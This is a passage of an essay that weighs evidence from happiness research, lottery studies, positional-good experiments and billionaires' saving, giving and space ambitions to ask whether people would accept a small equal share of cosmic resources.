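All these sums are tiny on a cosmic scale. $10 million invested at 4 per cent provides $400,000 a year. If every $10,000 of spending still required 2.4 kilowatts, that income would use about 100 kilowatts, and one star like the Sun could supply that much to everyone alive 500 billion times over. For the income from $100 billion, it could do so 50 million times over. A person who chose the top prize may therefore have a satiable want that is larger than most people's. The answers don't show which of these people would still want more after receiving a galaxy.

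Even a small share of people with wants that never run out could matter. If a fifth of humanity would choose the top prize, and one in ten of those had such wants, that would be about 160 million people. The compromise could not satisfy them, so its supporters would have to outvote them or offer them something in exchange for their agreement.

Some economists replied that earlier research had shown wants to be insatiable. Bain's *Is modern economics built on a lie?* says they cited Richard Easterlin, who used an American survey that ran from 1975 to 1991. Respondents reported which of ten goods, including a holiday home, a second car and foreign travel, they had and which they wanted. Easterlin concluded that people went on wanting about two more of these goods than they had, however much their incomes rose.

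Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, reanalysed the survey using all 11,865 participants, whereas Easterlin had used selected groups. About a third had no unfulfilled wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer on average. Bain adds that only about half wanted a lot of money, or a job that paid much more than average. Journal reviewers objected that the survey's list of ten goods cannot cover everything a person might want. Bain replies that reviewers never raised this objection against Easterlin. Bain's complaint is fair, but the list is still weak evidence for either side, because someone who owned all ten goods could not report wanting an eleventh.

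The question about wanting a lot of money avoids that problem, but the proportion who said yes rose between the 1970s and the 1990s. Bain links the rise to cuts in public services. If people's wants can grow that much in twenty years, a share that satisfies them when they sign an agreement may not satisfy them later.

### Income and happiness

The best-known evidence for a plateau in happiness comes from Kahneman and Deaton's *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (2010), which analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup survey of Americans. People's overall rating of their lives rose steadily with the logarithm of income. But their emotional well-being, based on yes-or-no questions about feelings such as enjoyment and worry on the previous day, stopped improving at about $75,000 a year.

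Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found no income level at which well-being stopped rising. He messaged 33,391 employed Americans on their smartphones at random moments, asking how they felt on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". In 1.7 million answers, well-being rose with the logarithm of income at almost exactly the same rate above $80,000 as below it. Killingsworth thinks earlier research missed this because it used yes-or-no questions. In the earlier data, more than 70 per cent of answers from the poorest people were as positive as the questions allowed, so richer people had little room to score higher.

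Killingsworth applies the same criticism to a worldwide analysis by Jebb and colleagues (2018), which put the plateau in daily feelings at about $75,000. It also found that people's ratings of their lives level off at a higher income. The criticism doesn't explain this second plateau, which he acknowledges as an exception to the usual finding.

The two sides then examined the smartphone data together in *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023). They found a plateau only among the least happy 15 to 20 per cent of people, whose happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then barely changed. Among the happiest 30 per cent, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it. They suggest that the unhappy group may have troubles that money cannot relieve, such as bereavement or depression. If so, the plateau is not evidence of satiable wants, because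 these people are far from having everything they want.

Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) also stress that income has a small effect on happiness. Median happiness in households earning $250,000 was only about 5 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than in households earning $15,000. Kahneman and Deaton had found that a fourfold difference in income affects happiness less than a third as much as a headache does.

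Comparisons between people in one country cannot show whether money is meeting what Keynes called absolute needs or relative ones. If richer Americans are happier only because they are ahead of other Americans, making everyone rich would make nobody happier. Comparisons between countries are more useful. *Subjective Well-Being and Income* (Stevenson and Wolfers 2013) used surveys from 155 countries with over 95 per cent of the world's population. It found that average life ratings rose with the logarithm of national income per person, and more steeply above $15,000 than below it. *Economic development and emotional well-being*, a study of 33 European countries, found a similar link for daily feelings, including within countries as their economies changed. These results don't rule out relative needs, because people may still compare themselves with foreigners. Experiments on relative standing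 test those needs more directly.

The strongest recent evidence for a plateau comes from *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing* (Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025), which analysed data on more than a million people using algorithms that assume no particular shape for the relationship between income and life satisfaction. Life satisfaction stopped rising at household incomes of about £40,000 in Britain and €50,000 in Germany, after adjusting for household size. The study found no plateau in the United States, but the highest income category there was "$100,000 or above", so it could hardly have detected one.

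Two features of the method may exaggerate the plateau. The algorithms compared people with similar health, working hours and housing, which are some of the main things that money can improve. They also split people into groups and predict one value for each. Where there are too few rich people to justify another split, the prediction stays flat even if the true value keeps rising.

### Why a logarithmic relation is not satiation

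A logarithmic curve never becomes flat, but on an ordinary graph it rises steeply and then seems to flatten out. Stevenson and Wolfers think many claims about an income threshold come from glancing at graphs like this. Killingsworth points out that such a curve implies the same difference in well-being between households earning $20,000 and $60,000 as between those earning $60,000 and $180,000.

A 5-point gap in happiness between incomes of $15,000 and $250,000 works out at about 4 points for every tenfold increase in income. If this pattern continued without limit, someone who accepted the compromise and took an equal share of 0.01 per cent of the cosmos, four tenfold steps below an equal share of all of it, would be about 16 points less happy. That loss is more than three times the gap between the two American households, whereas a person with satiable wants would lose almost nothing.

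### The very wealthy

Few of these studies included anyone really rich. Only eight people in the American poll that Stevenson and Wolfers used had incomes above $500,000, and all eight said they were very happy. In Killingsworth's first study, about 1.2 per cent of participants, or 400 people, had incomes that high.

Killingsworth later compared his original participants with two wealthy groups from older research: millionaires from around the world and people from the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires?*, people with low incomes rated their life satisfaction just above 4 out of 7, and the wealthy groups rated theirs close to 6. BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024) gives 5.5 to 6 for the wealthy and about 4.6 for people earning $100,000 a year. The gap between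 the wealthy and middle earners was nearly three times the gap between middle and low earners.

This is good evidence against a plateau at ordinary incomes, but much weaker evidence about where wants end. According to Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, the Forbes group had only 49 people, all surveyed in the 1980s and each worth more than $125 million. If both wealthy groups scored between 5.5 and 6, the difference between millionaires and the richest people in America was at most half a point. People who already score 6 can also rise only one more point, however much richer they become. The comparison also doesn't prove that money made the wealthy more satisfied. The figures don't measure whether the wealthy would want or accept more, and their saving and giving are better evidence of that.

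### Lottery winners

People with high incomes may be happier for reasons other than the money. For example, cheerful or healthy people may find it easier to earn more. Studies of lottery winners can avoid this problem because the winners are picked by chance.

Early studies of lottery winners found little gain in happiness. Donnelly and colleagues mention one in which people who had won about $480,000 on average were no happier than their neighbours and took less pleasure in ordinary activities. In another, 137 people with average winnings of about $200,000 were under more stress in the year they won and slightly better off two years later. Kim and Oswald (2019), in *Happy Lottery Winners and LT Bias*, call it perplexing how hard it has been to show that windfalls make people happier. One difficulty is that people who buy more tickets win more often, so winners may differ from everyone else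 before they win.

Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) ran a much larger study in Sweden. The Conversation's *Euromillions jackpot* reports that it included more than 2,500 winners, with an average prize of $106,000. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than similar people who won little or nothing, and the difference lasted more than five years. Happiness also seemed to rise, but the researchers say in Stockholm University's *Does winning the lottery make you happier?* that they could not distinguish this effect from zero. A smaller German study, reported by the magazine Money (2019), also found that winning raised life satisfaction.

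The uncertain result for happiness is not a sign of satiation, because the expected gain is far too small to detect with a few thousand people. Invested at 4 per cent, $106,000 adds about $4,200 a year. For a household that earns $50,000, the logarithmic relation in the smartphone data predicts a gain of about 0.15 points out of 100.

Stockholm University's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life* reports that most winners still had a significant part of the money ten years later, and that many had reduced their working hours. Those who worked less gave up some income in exchange for time, so extra money had become less valuable to them. But they would have had to work for that income, whereas automated industry in space might provide wealth without any work. Their choice therefore reveals little about whether someone would decline a second galaxy.

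### From a few factors of ten to thirty

The table compares the range of the evidence with the increases in energy use that the compromise involves. For the Forbes group, it uses an assumed yield of 4 per cent a year on $125 million.

| Comparison | Tenfold steps |
|---|---|
| Lowest to highest incomes in Killingsworth's smartphone study | 1.6 |
| An income of $15,000 to that of the poorest person in the Forbes group | 2.5 |
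| Smallest to largest prize in the ideal-life survey | 7 |
| Today's energy use to one star each | 23.2 |
| Today's energy use to an equal part of 0.01% of the cosmos | 30.6 |
| Today's energy use to an equal part of everything | 34.6 |

Nobody has measured happiness over more than a few of these steps, and the seven in the ideal-life survey were imaginary. On the scales researchers now use, the logarithmic relation cannot continue all the way to owning a star. At 4 points per step, someone at the midpoint of a 100-point scale today would reach the top after about 12 steps, only halfway there.

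The relation might end because human well-being has a ceiling, which would help the compromise, or only because the rating scale has a top score. In the life-rating question that Stevenson and Wolfers used, the top of the ladder is "the best possible life for you". New technology would raise people's idea of the best possible life, so a person with a thousand stars might still rate their life 8 out of 10 while living far better than anyone who answers 8 today. Equal scores from people in such different circumstances would not show that their wants were equally satisfied.

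Stated wants have a similar weakness, because people can't ask for things they have never imagined. An American who owned all ten goods on Easterlin's list in 1975 would have seemed to want nothing more, but could not have asked for a smartphone. The horse-owning society in Trammell's thought experiment makes the same mistake on a larger scale. People who chose $10 million for their ideal life were probably thinking of an ordinary lifespan. Over the 1,400 years that Bostrom considers possible, $10 million without interest comes to about $7,000 a year.

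Such mistakes could be enormous without affecting the compromise, as long as wants have a limit. One star could support an income of $400,000 a year for about 4 × 10²¹ people. If each person had a star, it would cover their wants even if these were a billion trillion times larger than most people said in the ideal-life survey. A 0.01 per cent share would cover wants 24 million times larger again. The greater danger is that some people's wants have no limit, and a survey whose largest prize is $100 billion cannot identify those people.

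## Experiments and prices on status and on things that cannot be copied

Some wants would go unmet even if everyone owned a galaxy, because only one person can be the richest in town and there is only one Jerusalem.

### Hirsch's limits to growth

The economist Fred Hirsch (1976) argued in *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity* that no amount of economic growth can satisfy people's desires for social distinction, exclusive access and positions of leadership. The essay is a chapter of *Social Limits to Growth*, the book in which he coined the term "positional good". *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977), The Harvard Crimson's review of the book, illustrates the argument with a man in a circus crowd who stands on tiptoe to see better. Soon everyone does the same, and nobody sees better than before.

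Hirsch never precisely defined "positional good". Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, concludes that he meant scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, at least if quality is to be maintained. These include non-replicable goods, such as Old Master paintings, and things people enjoy because others lack them. Most economists now follow Robert Frank, who uses the term for goods that people judge largely by comparison with others of the same kind. Tyssedal points out that people may compete just as hard for Hirsch's goods even if nobody cares about status. For example, people may want coastal land to be near the sea, and the amount of coast is limited.

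Hirsch described three things that can happen when too many people want such a good. If access is open, crowding spoils it, as when new suburbs cut older ones off from the countryside. If access is restricted, the price rises until only the richest can pay. If the good is a leadership job, people spend more and more years in education to compete for the same number of posts.

Hirsch also expected the problem to get worse with growth, because people who have enough food and clothing turn to goods of this kind. The compromise would give everyone enough of those basics at once. But *Are there social limits to growth?*, a discussion paper from Statistics Norway, argues that the price of status should rise too, possibly by enough that people seek less of it despite being richer. In theory, then, richer societies could seek either more or less status than poorer ones.

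### More, or more than others

In a 1998 survey, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked staff and students at Harvard's School of Public Health how much they cared about relative position. One question offered a choice between earning $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. About half chose the first option, preferring to earn half as much if it meant earning more than others.

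According to *Mea Culpa*, a blog post that summarises this research, people cared most about relative position in attractiveness and intelligence, and least about it in holiday time. A second survey by Solnick and Hemenway, in 2005, found that people were less concerned about position in health and safety than in most other things. *Do You Prefer Having More or More than Others?* (Grolleau and Saïd, 2008) reported mostly similar results in France.

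A larger survey suggests that one half is too high for the general population. Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, asked 1,552 people in Germany to choose between €3,000 a month while others get €2,000, and €4,000 while others get €6,000. Only 32.8 per cent chose to be ahead, although it would have cost them a quarter of their income rather than half, as in the smaller survey. Part of the difference may be that the German survey let people say they had no preference. The share who chose to be ahead was 25.3 per cent for leisure and 16.4 per cent for debt. A child's intelligence was the only item for which more people chose to be ahead of others than to be better off in absolute terms.

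These results give little support to Hirsch's forecast. In the German survey, people in households with at least €5,000 a month were about 8 percentage points less likely than the poorest to choose the higher relative income, though the gap could be due to chance. People satisfied with their income were slightly more likely to choose it, which fits Hirsch better, but this effect was also weak.

Relative position can also change how people use their time. Obst (2025), in *Keeping Up by Working More*, asked university students to choose between higher income and shorter working hours. 36 per cent chose higher income when the choice had no effect on their relative income, compared with 47 per cent when it did. The design resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by working more whatever the others do, but everyone would be better off if they all worked less.

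These choices were hypothetical, and experiments on rank have had mixed results. Martinangeli and Windsteiger tried to replicate an earlier finding that people are especially keen to avoid last place. They found no evidence of it, though a modified version of their experiment gave some evidence that rank matters.

Research on well-being suggests a larger role for rank. *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being* (Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown, 2026) analysed data from more than 90,000 people in 109 countries. Income and income rank are almost perfectly correlated within a country, so the study separated them by comparing people in countries of very different wealth. Moving from the bottom to the top of a country's income distribution was associated with a rise of about one point on a ten-point scale of life satisfaction. Absolute income made no clear difference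 once the analysis accounted for rank.

Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues adjusted for each country's level of development, so much of what a rich country gives its people, such as good hospitals, would not show up as an effect of their own income. When they removed that adjustment, absolute income mattered again. This may explain why their result seems to contradict Stevenson and Wolfers, who found that average life ratings rise with national income.

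The study also found that the size of the gap between incomes hardly matters. Someone who earns $20,000 is about as badly affected by neighbours who earn $30,000 and $40,000 as by neighbours who earn $40,000 and $50,000. If the same is true of stars, people who care only about rank lose nothing under the compromise, because cutting everyone's share from 240 billion stars to 24 million doesn't change the ranking. Each of them would still like more than the others, but as a group they have no reason to insist on the whole cosmos.

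That argument works only if living people compare themselves with one another. If they compare themselves with the digital minds that hold the other 99.99 per cent, they might all feel that they ranked last. How much this would hurt may depend on their society, since the link between rank and well-being was about 80 per cent weaker in the countries with the most civic engagement. The study cannot show that civic engagement is the cause.

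### Land, planets and originals

Owning a distant galaxy doesn't increase the amount of land on Earth. There are about 149 million square kilometres of it, or 1.8 hectares for each of the 8.2 billion people alive. That is about two and a half football pitches each, and much of it is ice, desert or mountain.

Settling nearby worlds would help a little. Mars has almost as much surface as the Earth has land, so it would nearly double the land available. But beyond the Solar System, only about a dozen stars lie within ten light years, close enough to send a message and get a reply within twenty years. Nearly 700 million people would have to share each star.

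If the owners of Earth's land sold it to the highest bidders, how much land each person could buy would depend on their wealth relative to everyone else's. Suppose everyone spends the same fraction of their wealth on land. With equal shares of the cosmos, everyone could afford an average plot. But if 1 per cent of people owned 99 per cent of the wealth, the rest would get about 180 square metres each, whether the poorest person owned one star or a million galaxies. An equal division therefore matters for people who want to stay on Earth, even if every share is far larger than its owner needs for anything else.

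Copies could make some of these goods less scarce. If engineers could reproduce a Vermeer atom by atom, everyone who loves how it looks could have one. But a copy wouldn't satisfy a collector who wants the canvas that Vermeer touched. *Stratified Utopia* suggests that long conversations with a superintelligent AI might weaken such attachments, because fundamental physics has no special "here" and no clear line between an object and its perfect duplicate.

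The essay, however, counts attachment to particular things as a danger to the compromise. Such attachment makes it harder for living people to agree with each other, but it also helps keep their demands close to Earth. Someone who cares only about the original Jerusalem has no use for another galaxy, which they could fill with copies of the city if copies made them equally happy.

### What a high price uses up

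Lukas Finnveden argues in a comment on *Cosmic NIMBYs and the Repugnant Conclusion* that fierce competition for land on Earth need not use up much of the cosmos, because the price of a thing is different from the resources it uses up. Land in interesting places could become so valuable that people trade vast amounts of computing power for it, but the sellers would then use that computing power for something else.

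For example, suppose that Ben gives Anna a million stars for a house by a lake. The lake uses no more energy than before, and the stars still exist. Whether the sale is good from an impartial point of view depends on what Anna does with the stars. She may give most of them away if she has satiable preferences, but if she wants endless copies of herself, they are as lost to impartial ends as if Ben had wanted the same thing.

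*Stratified Utopia* makes a similar point, that status is "mostly about price, not stars". People today show off by buying expensive objects rather than by owning the greatest weight of them, and distant matter would be cheap because there is so much of it. The essay adds that rivals who try to outspend each other end up where they started, so they have a reason to agree to stop.

The distinction fails when people show status by using things up. In an auction only the winner pays, and the money goes to the seller, whereas in Hirsch's example of longer education everyone spends extra years studying that nobody gets back. Frank argues in *Are Positional Externalities Different?* that status rivalry causes other people large, hard-to-avoid economic costs as well as bad feelings. The cosmic equivalent would be a contest to blow up the most stars or to keep the largest region of space empty as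 a private park. Turning a galaxy into a work of art would be another example, since the galaxy could not support anyone while it was on display.

In the standard economic model of such a contest, everyone burns resources and whoever burns the most wins. If the prize is worth the same to every rival, the total they burn is, on average, what the prize is worth to one of them. Ten people who would each give a million stars to come first would destroy about a million stars in total. There could be many such contests, but people can destroy only what they own, so if living people have 0.01 per cent of the cosmos, they can waste at most that much.

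The danger is greater before anyone has agreed on the shares. A person who expects to need galaxies to impress a rival will not agree to give up 99.99 per cent of them unless the rival does the same. One remedy is a limit that binds everyone at once. Another is a tax on wasteful display, similar to Frank's proposal to charge for positional spending as if it were pollution. People might also remove the desire itself. *Cosmic NIMBYs and the Repugnant Conclusion* suggests that digital people who could edit their own minds would presumably choose not to have wants that can be satisfied only if others lose.

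Some wants require matter even when people aren't competing with each other. The same post gives the example of many people insisting on a private planet. Giving one to everyone now alive would take 8.2 billion planets, which the Milky Way could probably supply many times over. This demand would become a serious obstacle only if the new beings that people with impartial views want to create had the same taste.

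### Near resources for everyday values

*Stratified Utopia* bases its proposal on different values favoring different places. Everyday values, which it calls "mundane", get the inner shells. They give more weight to the near future, and they depend on the actual atoms as well as the pattern the atoms form. "Exotic" values get the outer shells. They treat all times alike and depend only on the pattern, so a simulated world is as good as a physical one. The innermost shell is the present world without atrocities such as extreme poverty. The outermost might contain no conscious beings, only matter arranged to suit some value that people today could not understand.

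A simple formula shows what each side gains from this arrangement. Let x be the fraction of near resources that goes to exotic values, and y the fraction of distant resources. Each side cares 100 times as much about one kind as about the other:

- Mundane values get 100(1 − x) + (1 − y).
- Exotic values get x + 100y.

| Division | Mundane values | Exotic values |
|---|---|---|
| Half of everything each | 50.5 | 50.5 |
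| Near resources to mundane values, distant ones to exotic values | 100 | 100 |
| The reverse | 1 | 1 |
| Everything to mundane values | 101 | 0 |

By giving up what it cares less about, each side nearly doubles its score and gets 99 per cent of what it could have had by taking everything. Nash bargaining from an equal division leads to this result, and so would an ordinary market. The formula is less realistic if those with exotic values need nearby matter to launch their probes, because they would then care about nearby resources too.

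The essay also considers dividing the cosmos by time. Living people and their descendants could have everything for a million years, after which it would be used to satisfy exotic values. The essay rejects this because the last generation would face eviction, and every holy place would eventually go to someone who wanted it for another purpose.

The essay puts the chance of something like this happening at 5 per cent by multiplying four rough probabilities: 75 per cent that resources go to whoever values them most, 50 per cent that both kinds of value have comparable influence, 45 per cent that their holders still want different resources when the division takes place, and 30 per cent that the division lasts. These are guesses, and multiplying them is correct only if each is estimated assuming the earlier conditions hold. A reader complained that the essay had started from an attractive ending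 and looked for arguments to support it, and the author agreed.

### Disputes among the living

The same reader objected that some people's utopias are terrible by the standards of others, so no division of space can satisfy both. The author replied that such conflicts between mundane and exotic values are rare, but conceded that contested holy places are a problem. Some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Jewish Temple on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, and others would mourn if someone destroyed the Al-Aqsa Mosque to make room for it.

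The formula shows why abundance doesn't help here. Suppose both sides are living people who care 100 times as much about near resources as about distant ones. Their scores add up to 101 however they divide the resources, so one side can gain only if the other loses. Getting all the distant galaxies would compensate one side for losing only a hundredth of the near resources. For a holy place, the ratio could be far higher than 100 to one, and believers may find any offer of compensation insulting.

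People may also disagree about what kind of neighbours they want. One reader asked whether someone who wanted to live for ever, or have a mechanical body, would have to leave Earth. The author thought this a plausible bargain, unless people don't mind living next door to immortal robots. The author also imagined everyone keeping one traditional human body on Earth and running millions of copies elsewhere. That would suit people who are happy to live as copies, but not someone who wants to be immortal in their home town.

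The rest of the Solar System raises similar disputes. Elvis and Milligan propose in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (2019) that people should develop at most one eighth of it. They argue that this is less restrictive than it sounds, since an eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is more than a million times Earth's known reserves of iron ore. They chose an eighth because exponential growth gives little warning. An economy that uses an eighth of the available resources is three doublings away from using all of them, which would take about 60 years at 3.5 per cent growth a year, or three years if self-copying machines doubled their use every year.

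This proposal fits well with the compromise in terms of mass. One eighth of the planets' mass is more than a hundred times what Armstrong and Sandberg's solar collectors would need to launch probes to every reachable galaxy. But their plan takes most of that material from Mercury and leaves no planet behind. This would be allowed under a rule that protects seven eighths of the Solar System's mass, but not under one that protects seven eighths of each planet. People who want wilderness may care much more about the second rule, and someone who hopes to live in a city on Mars may object to both.

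Nobody yet has clear authority to decide what happens to Mars. The Outer Space Treaty, as The Space Review quotes it, says that celestial bodies are "not subject to national appropriation", so no government can claim Mars and turn it into a park or a city. An agreement that gives living people the Milky Way and leaves other galaxies to impartial ends would not settle the dispute either, because everyone in it is among the living people who would share the Milky Way. Offering them more galaxies would help only if some of them would give up their plans for Mars in exchange for distant stars.

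## The observed conduct and ambitions of the very rich

A few people already have far more money than they can spend on themselves. How they use it is evidence of what people want when they are very rich, because the money is real, unlike the lottery prizes in the ideal-life survey.

### What the richest Americans do with their money

*How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?* (Balkir, Saez and colleagues, 2025) matched Forbes magazine's lists of the 400 richest Americans to tax returns for the people and their businesses. In 2018–20, the average fortune in roughly this group was $8 billion. The table shows what happened to the income from that fortune in an average year, counting the owner's share of business profits even if the business kept them.

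| | Share of wealth | Average fortune |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 5.5% | $440 million |
| Taxes | 1.3% | $104 million |
| Gifts to charity | 0.6% | $48 million |
| Left to spend or save | 3.6% | About $290 million |

An owner would have had to spend almost $800,000 a day to use up this income. Even then, the fortune would have grown whenever share prices rose.

Balkir and colleagues treat these people's spending, which they did not measure, as negligible beside the growth of their fortunes, and write that saving rates at the top "tend towards 100%". Their tax data allow a rough check. From 2010 to 2019, the group's taxable income was only about a third of the rise in its wealth, so even if its members had spent all that income, they would have saved about three dollars for every dollar they spent. The ratio was probably much higher, since Tax Policy Center's *The Rich’s Real Tax Trick Isn’t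 ‘Buy, Borrow, Die’* reports that the very rich spend far less than their taxable income and borrow little against their shares.

Much of this saving requires no decision, though. A founder whose shares double in price saves the gain just by keeping them, and selling would mean paying tax and losing control of the company. A high saving rate is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that the very rich want more.

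### Wealth valued for itself

Economists usually assume that people save to spend later. Carroll (2000), in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, argues that this cannot explain why the very rich save as much as they do. In a standard model of saving for old age and emergencies, the richest households build up much less wealth than the richest 1 per cent of Americans have, even if the model makes them extremely patient. The modelled households also start running down their savings by about the age of 80, which the real households show no sign of doing. The real households also buy little guaranteed income for life, which people would buy if they wanted to spend everything before they died.

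Wanting to provide for their children does not seem to explain why the rich save. In a 1992 survey, only 4 per cent of the richest households put leaving an inheritance among their five main reasons for saving. In two surveys, none of the rich, elderly and childless people said they had spent more than their income that year, compared with 23 per cent of those with children. Carroll had data on few childless people, but tax records on people who died in 1982 fit the same pattern, with those without children leaving about as much as those with them.

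Carroll concludes that the rich either value wealth for itself or get something from holding it, such as power or status. In the paper's main example, a person with lifetime wealth w spends c and gets a utility of

−1/c + log(w − c + 1).

The first term is the value of spending, which soon levels off. The second is the value of the remaining wealth, which rises more slowly at first but never stops rising. People whose wealth is 1 or less spend it all, and above that level the fraction saved grows with wealth. *Consumption Taxes and the Constitution* (2026) likewise counts the satisfaction of owning and wielding wealth as a kind of consumption, which a tax on purchases would miss.

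This behaviour is also possible if the value of wealth has a ceiling, so it does not prove that the rich have insatiable wants. The table compares Carroll's example with a version that replaces the logarithm with −2/√(w − c + 1), which never rises above zero.

| Lifetime wealth | Saved, if the value of wealth has no ceiling | Saved, if it has a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 71% | 58% |
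| 100 | 90% | 74% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 91% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 97% |

Saving approaches 100 per cent whether or not the desire for wealth is satiable. A high saving rate therefore shows only that this desire fades more slowly than the desire for things to buy. Someone with a satiable desire for wealth would be almost fully satisfied with a small share of the cosmos, despite saving nearly everything today.

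Habit and the desire to control a firm are other possible explanations. The mining magnate William Boyce Thompson and the steelmaker Andrew Carnegie both promised themselves they would retire at a certain level of wealth, but kept working. They may have wanted more money, or they may not have known how to stop. A founder may also keep shares only for the votes that come with them. Carroll counts power as one of the benefits of wealth, which is reasonable in a model of saving, but a founder who wants to run one company doesn't necessarily want to own a galaxy.

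### Plans for Mars, the Sun and beyond

Some of the richest people have said what they want to do on a larger scale. The most detailed document is SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public. It describes the goal of a "perpetually expanding spacefaring civilization" that reaches Kardashev Type II, meaning it uses all the power of its star.

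The filing also says that the company pays its founder, Elon Musk, a salary of $54,080 a year. He can earn a billion shares if SpaceX reaches a series of market values, up to $7.5 trillion, and establishes a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. Another 302 million shares depend partly on data centres beyond Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year, about five times as much power as humanity uses now. Musk can already vote with all these shares, which carry ten votes each, so the awards increase his control of the company long before he can make any money from them.

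When SpaceX took over his AI company, xAI, in February 2026, Musk went further and wrote of making "a sentient sun to understand the Universe" (Fortune, 2026). According to Universe Today, he also proposed launching 500 to 1,000 terawatts of AI satellites a year from the Moon, to harness "a non-trivial percentage of the sun's power". At a steady 1,000 terawatts a year, capturing 1 per cent of the Sun's output would take 4 billion years, so the plan depends on industry that keeps growing. Musk expects the plan to lead to self-growing lunar bases, a civilisation on Mars and eventually "expansion to the universe".

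These statements also helped to sell shares. Fortune (2026) calls the filing unusually promotional, and reports that traders on a prediction market gave SpaceX less than a 20 per cent chance of sending people to Mars by 2030. However, the company's capital spending in 2025 was $20.7 billion, more than its revenue of $18.7 billion. Most of the capital spending went on AI. Companies often invest on this scale because they expect to profit later, so the spending doesn't show that settling the universe is the real motive.

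Jeff Bezos, who founded Amazon and the rocket company Blue Origin, has predicted that millions of people will live in space within a couple of decades, mostly "because they want to", while robots do the work on the Moon (Royle, 2025, *Jeff Bezos says ‘millions of people’ will be living in space*). Bill Gates, by contrast, thinks there is enough to do on Earth, so great wealth evidently doesn't make everyone interested in space.

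The parts of these plans that have a definite size would fit easily within the compromise. A Type II civilisation needs one star, and policy C would give every living person 24 million. But Musk's plan would use the Sun, which many other people also care about. The wish for perpetual expansion has no definite size, so no share could satisfy it fully.

### Consumption, power and unlimited projects

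Carroll points out that greed, love of power, pride in winning and a desire to do good can all lead to the same saving behavior. The motive matters a great deal for the compromise, because people with different motives would respond differently to a small share.

Wants for consumption are the easiest to satisfy. The oil tycoon H. L. Hunt, once the richest man in the world, said that for practical purposes someone with $200,000 a year was as well off as he was. He also called money "just a way of keeping score", and cutting everyone's share by the same proportion wouldn't change who was ahead.

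The power that comes with great wealth is harder to replace. Cornelius Vanderbilt, who made his fortune in shipping and railways, said, "If you give away the surplus, you give away the control." Under the compromise, living people would give away 99.99 per cent of the cosmos, and control over it. They could still be secure and rich, but anyone who wanted to decide what happens everywhere would lose nearly everything they cared about.

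An unlimited project may or may not put its backer in competition with others for cosmic resources. SpaceX's stated mission includes extending "the light of consciousness to the stars". If Musk mainly wants this to happen, he may be glad for other people to fill distant galaxies with conscious beings, and he would not need to own those galaxies himself. But if he wants to be the one who does it, or wants the beings to share his values, he would be competing with the impartial side for the same matter. His statements and spending don't show which he wants, because either motive would so far have led him to build rockets.

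### What cheap generosity would take

The compromise also depends on whether people who control vast wealth would share a little of it. The blogger Rudolf L estimates that after American billionaires' wealth had doubled 16 times, they could afford about $500,000 for everyone on Earth by giving 1 per cent of it to people in other countries. The doublings refer to what their wealth can buy to meet human needs, so rising prices don't count.

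Sixteen doublings multiply wealth by 65,536. Before that growth, the same 1 per cent would provide only $7.63 each. Sixteen doublings would take 160 years if wealth doubled every ten years, but only eight years if AI made it double every six months. Each further doubling would halve the share of wealth needed, so after 26 doublings in total, about 0.001 per cent would be enough. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander's reply to Rudolf L, similarly suggests that a tiny amount of redistribution, together with private charity, might let even the poor live like kings.

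Current giving makes a 1 per cent share look affordable. The richest Americans give away 0.6 per cent of their wealth a year, which adds up to 1 per cent every 20 months. Not every billionaire would have to take part. Carnegie gave away more than 90 per cent of his fortune before he died, and if people who give that much held one ninetieth of billionaire wealth, they could provide the whole 1 per cent.

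The very rich often give to institutions that do little for a poor family in another country. Carroll's examples include Duke University and the Getty museum. Davidson and colleagues observe that some people give a fixed fraction of their money, however much good it does. This is encouraging, because a fixed fraction of a much larger fortune might eventually reach everyone, though not if donors kept spending it on grander museums.

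Much of the giving also happens at death. Figures from Balkir and colleagues imply that when unmarried members of the Forbes group died, deductions from their estates, mainly for gifts to charity, came to about 21 per cent of their wealth as estimated by Forbes. That equals about 35 years of giving at the rate of living members. A model by the law professor Louis Kaplow, reviewed in Jotwell, predicts that people who value wealth for itself will spend and give less during their lives, and so leave more when they die. If medicine stopped ageing, many gifts now made at death might not come for centuries.

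Even if the rich reliably gave away 1 per cent of their wealth, they would meet only half of the compromise. They would have shown that they were willing to provide for everyone else, but they would still control the other 99 per cent. Nothing in present giving suggests that most of them would give nearly all their wealth to impartial ends, although Carnegie's example shows that a few might.

### How far today's fortunes are a guide

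There is good reason to doubt Carroll's suspicion that most people would behave like the rich if they had as much money, because lists of billionaires select for founders who didn't stop at a smaller fortune. A founder who would be content with $10 million can sell their company and retire when they have it, and will then never appear on such a list. Heirs haven't been selected for ambition in the same way, but those who spent or gave away their inheritance have dropped off the list too. Lottery winners would be a fairer sample of ordinary people, but their prizes are far too small to show what they would do with billions.

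Billionaires today have influence that others lack because they can hire thousands of talented people, whose time is scarce. If AI did all the work and everyone owned plenty of machines, extra wealth might bring much less influence over other people. But money might also become more powerful, because its owners could buy unlimited skilled work without having to persuade anyone to do it. Present behaviour can't show which effect would be larger, and a person who now accumulates money to gain influence might respond very differently to each.

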